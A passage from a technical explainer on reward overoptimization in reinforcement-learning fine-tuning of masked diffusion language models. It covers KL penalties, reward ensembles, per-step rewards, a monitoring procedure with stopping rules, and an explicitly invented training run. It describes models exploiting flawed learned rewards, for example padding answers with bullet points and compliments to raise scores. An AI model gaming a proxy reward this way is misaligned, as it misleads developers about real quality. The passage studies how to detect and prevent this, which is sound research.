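\pi^*(x_0) &= \sum_{\tau \text{ ending in } x_0} \pi^*(\tau) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(x_0)\,e^{\tilde R(x_0)/\beta}/Z
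\end{aligned}$$

The first line is largest when its last KL divergence is zero, which gives the second line. The third line sums over all the ways of filling in the same text. There is only one $Z$ because there is only one starting state.

Karrer and colleagues (2026) derive the general version in *Discrete Adjoint Matching* and state that its condition holds for all the models they study. Wang and colleagues prove the same result for DRAKES, provided the network is flexible enough to represent the optimum. *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (2026) also notes that reward tilting carries over almost unchanged to discrete diffusion because it does not rely on continuous values.

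In the San Francisco example, the reference model writes "San Francisco" and "Los Angeles" equally often. San Francisco has a reward of 1 and Los Angeles 0, with the same β as before. At "In □ □ .", the average of $\exp(\tilde R/\beta)$ over possible answers is 5, and after filling in "San" it is 9. The optimal model multiplies the reference probability of "San" by the ratio of the second average to the first, which gives 0.5 × 9/5 = 0.9. It then writes "San Francisco" 90 per cent of the time, which matches the tilted distribution.

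So and colleagues train a model towards these adjusted probabilities, which they estimate from sampled completions. They tested the method on a toy problem with two tokens and 91 possible values for each, where they could compute the optimum exactly. Their method converged to the optimum, while diffu-GRPO levelled off short of it, probably because of its one-step estimate. On LLaDA-8B with 128-token answers, their method scored 89.2 per cent on Sudoku, compared with 23.8 per cent for diffu-GRPO. The two were almost equal on GSM8K, at 75.7 and 75.6 per cent.

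Reaching the optimum doesn't make it a good one, however, since the tilt follows the proxy reward, errors included.

The bias could affect DiffusionGemma, which starts from random tokens. But its sampler keeps replacing uncertain tokens, so the final text probably depends little on the starting tokens, and the bias may be small.

### What the penalty measures in practice

The three-line argument assumes that the penalty can be computed during training and that it applies to the process that generates the text. Neither assumption fully holds for most masked models.

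Along a trajectory, the penalty is the sum of the log-probability ratios for the filled tokens, which takes one call per step to each model. Most methods save compute by using ELBOs instead. Ou and colleagues found that the reward stayed low with the usual estimator, which contains an exponential, but that half the squared difference between the two ELBOs worked. However, squaring makes noise add to the penalty. If the error in the difference has a standard deviation of 3, it adds 4.5 to the average penalty even if the model hasn't changed. Using the same maskings for both ELBOs, as in VRPO, also reduces this error.

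The decoder causes a different problem because, as Tang and colleagues pointed out, its real distribution doesn't match the ELBO. Suppose training has reached the optimum in the San Francisco example, a 90 to 10 split between the cities, with a KL divergence of only 0.37 from the reference model. A decoder that always takes the most likely token will still produce "San Francisco" every time. A decoder that samples both blanks at once will produce "San Angeles" or "Los Francisco" 18 per cent of the time, although the optimum gives those answers zero probability. A small KL penalty therefore doesn't guarantee that the generated text stays varied or close to the reference model's.

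One fix is to make the choice of which positions to fill part of the model. *A Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning Framework for Fine-Tuning Discrete Diffusion Models* describes LLaDOU, which ranks the blank positions with a learned score and treats the selection as part of each action, so the penalty can also include the selection's probability. Another fix is to generate text from left to right, as JustGRPO does during training.

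A developer can also avoid the problem by anchoring the model to data. NVIDIA's DDRL adds the ordinary denoising loss on real images to the reward objective, and the same loss exists for masked text. Using it for text requires good answers to train on, but no estimate of how likely the decoder is to produce them. LLaDA 1.5 already includes a little of this loss in its preference training.

### Ensembles and gated penalties

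A reward model reads only the finished text, so ensembles built for autoregressive models should work on diffusion models without changes. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes three ways to combine the scores: take the average, take the lowest, or subtract a multiple of the variance from the average. Suppose three reward models score a padded answer and a plain one:

| Answer | Scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus variance |
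|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padded | 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.47 |
| Plain | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.6 | 0.60 |

Averaging scores the two answers equally, while the other rules score the plain one higher. But no rule would have helped if all three models had rewarded the padding. That is a real risk in text, since Bharadwaj and colleagues found that most reward models favour list formatting. Ensemble members with different training data or different tasks, such as a fact checker alongside a preference model, are more likely to disagree when one of them is wrong. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) lists further ways to measure uncertainty, including prompting a language model to rate its confidence in its judgment.

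GARDO's gate uses disagreement between reward scores to decide which outputs receive a KL penalty. Adapting it to text would mean replacing its two auxiliary image scores with text scores. Estimating the penalty would also take more maskings per answer, because the gate penalizes only about a tenth of the outputs, which leaves fewer estimates to average. If the estimate for one answer has a standard deviation of 3, the average over 64 answers has a standard deviation of about 0.4, compared with 1.2 for six answers. GARDO also replaces the reference model once the KL divergence passes a threshold, and a noisy estimate could trigger this too early.

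### Rewards on partly masked text

To score partly masked text, a method can fill in all the remaining blanks, as one variant of EGSPO does. Oba, Furuta and Okazaki (2026), in *Diffusion-State Policy Optimization for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, do this with a method called DiSPO:

1. During ordinary generation, save the denoiser's predictions for a partly masked text.
2. Draw two complete sets of tokens for the blanks from those predictions.
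3. Score both completed answers with the usual reward.
4. Make the newly filled tokens of the better answer more likely and those of the worse one less likely. Leave the tokens that were already visible out of the update.

The extra comparisons require no new samples, but scoring and training on them still take computation. On LLaDA-8B, DiSPO improved both diffu-GRPO and SPG on maths and planning tasks, with the largest gains in planning. *Advancing Reasoning in Diffusion Language Models with Denoising Process Rewards* (2025) also rewards intermediate steps to improve reasoning.

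Per-step rewards have therefore worked on diffusion language models, but there is a theoretical reason to doubt that they prevent overoptimization. Suppose each step earns the change it makes to an estimate $F$ of the final reward, and that $F$ equals $\tilde R$ for finished text. The sum over a trajectory is then

$$\sum_t \big[F(x_{t-1}) - F(x_t)\big] = \tilde R(x_0) - F(\text{all blanks})$$

The last term is the same for every answer to the prompt, so it doesn't change which answers have the highest total. These rewards make the updates less noisy but don't remove the incentive to exploit a flawed reward. Adding new scores, as Hu and colleagues do in MRO, can change that incentive, but the new scores may also be exploitable.

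A learned reward may also give unreliable scores to answers like "In San Angeles," which result from filling many blanks at once. An exact check marks these answers wrong, but a preference model was probably trained on few texts like them. DiSPO mostly chooses steps late in denoising, when fewer blanks remain, which should help.

### Dropping the standard deviation and scaling LoRA

The advice to drop GRPO's division by the standard deviation applies to text unchanged. Diffu-GRPO, DiSPO and the method in *Advancing Reasoning in Diffusion Language Models with Denoising Process Rewards* already subtract only the average. Leaving out the division matters a great deal for DiSPO, because in a group of two it would turn any difference in reward into advantages of +1 and −1.

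The evidence for these methods comes from rewards that check whether an answer is correct, which have little noise to amplify. With such rewards, dividing by the standard deviation mainly gives more weight to rare successes. If one of eight answers is correct, its advantage is 2.65 with the division and 0.88 without it. Removing the division should reduce overoptimization more when the reward is a learned preference score, because small differences in those scores are often noise.

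LoRA scaling also uses the same formula for text as for images, and many masked-model methods already train LoRA matrices. A developer could take a finished model, apply the LoRA correction at 25, 50 and 75 per cent of full strength, and compare human ratings. But scaling also changes the model's confidence, so a confidence-based decoder may fill the blanks in a different order or take more steps. The comparison should therefore fix the number of tokens per step. It is unclear whether anyone has tried this on a diffusion language model.

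### Rewarding varied answers

GARDO multiplies each positive advantage by the image's distance to its nearest neighbour in the group. For text, the distance could be measured between embeddings, vectors that represent the meaning of a whole answer, but two problems need attention.

Answers to the same question share a topic, so their embeddings may all be close together. If the nearest-neighbour distances are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08, multiplying by them almost erases the positive advantages while the negative ones keep their full size. That would be dangerous in a masked model, where clipping can fail to limit updates from negative advantages, and those updates can make training collapse. Dividing the distances by their average gives weights of 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6, which preserve the preference for unusual answers without shrinking the rewards overall.

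Embeddings may also be more sensitive to changes in wording than to changes in method. For maths and code, a language model could instead group the solutions by strategy, much as GPT-5 counted distinct strategies in the LaDi-RL experiments. This takes more computation and adds another judge that the model being trained could learn to exploit.

The weighting has a further risk when the reward is learned. An unusual answer with a high score may be a real discovery, but reward models are also most likely to overrate such answers. He and colleagues combine the weighting with their gate, and a text version should probably do the same.

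### Remedies tied to image training

Kim and Sim's RSA-FT trains on the lowest reward near an image instead of the reward of the image itself. It has no direct use in policy gradient training, but it could help designs such as DRAKES or the guided generation of Tejaswi and colleagues. There it would perturb the vectors that enter the reward model, but most small changes to a word's vector don't correspond to any word. Policy gradient training could instead score a few paraphrases of each answer and use the lowest score. If removing the bullet points lowers an answer's score from 0.9 to 0.6, its reward would be 0.6.

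GRPO-Guard's correction is specific to the probability ratios of flow models. For masked models, methods such as StableDRL are the better fit.

Some image methods protect diversity by staying close to the reference model in the early denoising steps. Confidence-based text decoders often postpone the most important choices, so protecting the early steps could miss them. A text version might apply a stronger penalty wherever the reference model's predictions have high entropy, at any step.

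### How to monitor a training run

Whichever remedy developers use, they still need to check whether the answers are really improving. Before training, they should set aside prompts for evaluation and fix the decoder's temperature, answer length, block length and number of tokens per step. Otherwise a change in the decoder could look like a change in the model. Rath and colleagues used 100 grade-school maths problems with 32 answers each, which is a reasonable starting point. For harder problems, they also sampled the untrained model with three random seeds, which shows how much scores vary by chance.

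A monitoring procedure could then run as follows:

1. At every update, log the average training reward, each part of that reward separately, the size of the gradient and the largest probability ratios. Estimate the KL divergence with the same maskings for both models.
2. Every 100 or 200 updates, generate answers to the evaluation prompts. Log a held-out reward, exact checks where they exist, answer length and the amount of formatting.
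3. From the same answers, measure diversity, and compare it with the starting model's. Where answers can be right or wrong, measure it among the correct ones as well.
4. Have people read the 20 answers with the highest training reward, 20 chosen at random, and 20 that the training reward ranks much higher than the held-out reward does. The first group is where exploits are most likely to appear, and the random answers show how common they are.
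5. At a few checkpoints, have people compare about 200 answers with the starting model's without knowing which is which. With 200 independent comparisons, chance alone usually keeps the result between 43 and 57 per cent.

Results from So and colleagues show why the parts of a reward should be plotted separately. On MATH500 with 256-token answers, their model averaged 0.92 for formatting, and diffu-GRPO averaged 0.70. Their model also had a higher total reward, 1.65 against 1.44, but it solved fewer problems, 36.4 per cent against 37.2. That is a difference of only four problems out of 500, but the higher total clearly came from formatting.

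Saving every answer with its own measurements also helps. Rath and colleagues logged only the average entropy of each batch, so they could not compute the entropy of the correct answers afterwards. Separating correct answers from wrong ones matters because much of the apparent loss of diversity in their experiments came from the GRPO model making fewer mistakes.

The stopping rules should be in place before the run begins:

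- If the training reward falls sharply while the gradient or the probability ratios jump, stop and repair the optimizer.
- If the held-out reward stays below its best value by more than chance for two evaluations in a row while the training reward rises, stop and return to the best held-out checkpoint.
- If diversity falls below a limit set in advance, such as 70 per cent of the starting model's, stop or strengthen the anchor.
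- If readers find the same trick in many of the top-scoring answers, stop and correct the reward, even if every curve looks healthy.

The thresholds are judgment calls and depend on how noisy the measurements are. A developer who uses the held-out reward to choose a checkpoint needs another measure, preferably human ratings, to report how good that checkpoint is.

### A worked example with invented numbers

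The next table shows an invented run in which a masked model trains on a learned preference reward. Both rewards are on a scale from 0 to 1. The gradient size is relative to its average early in the run, and the diversity column counts clearly different answers among 16 samples for the same prompt.

| Update | Training reward | Held-out reward | People prefer it to the starting model | KL divergence | Gradient size | Different answers |
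|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% | 0 | 1.0 | 12 |
| 200 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 58% | 4 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 400 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 64% | 9 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 600 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 57% | 16 | 1.2 | 9 |
| 800 | 0.81 | 0.52 | 42% | 25 | 1.1 | 7 |
| 850 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 6% | 70 | 40 | 3 |

Up to update 400, both rewards and the human ratings rise together. From 400 to 800 the model overoptimizes. The training reward climbs from 0.69 to 0.81, but the held-out reward falls and people end up preferring the starting model. The gradient stays at its normal size, so nothing is wrong with the optimizer. The top answers at update 800 open with a compliment and spread the same advice over nine bullet points.

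The held-out reward rule stops the run at update 800, after two evaluations below the best value, and restores the checkpoint from update 400. The diversity limit would also stop the run at update 800, because seven different answers is less than 70 per cent of 12.

Suppose the developer ignores both rules and continues. By update 850, training has collapsed. The training reward has fallen by more than half, the gradient is 40 times its normal size, and the answers are mostly repeated tokens. More maskings or a stricter clip might have prevented the collapse, but neither would have corrected the reward model's bias toward bullet points.

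After the collapse, a developer who watches only the training reward would likely restore the checkpoint with the highest reward, which is update 800. That would undo the collapse, but people like that checkpoint's answers less than those of the model before training.
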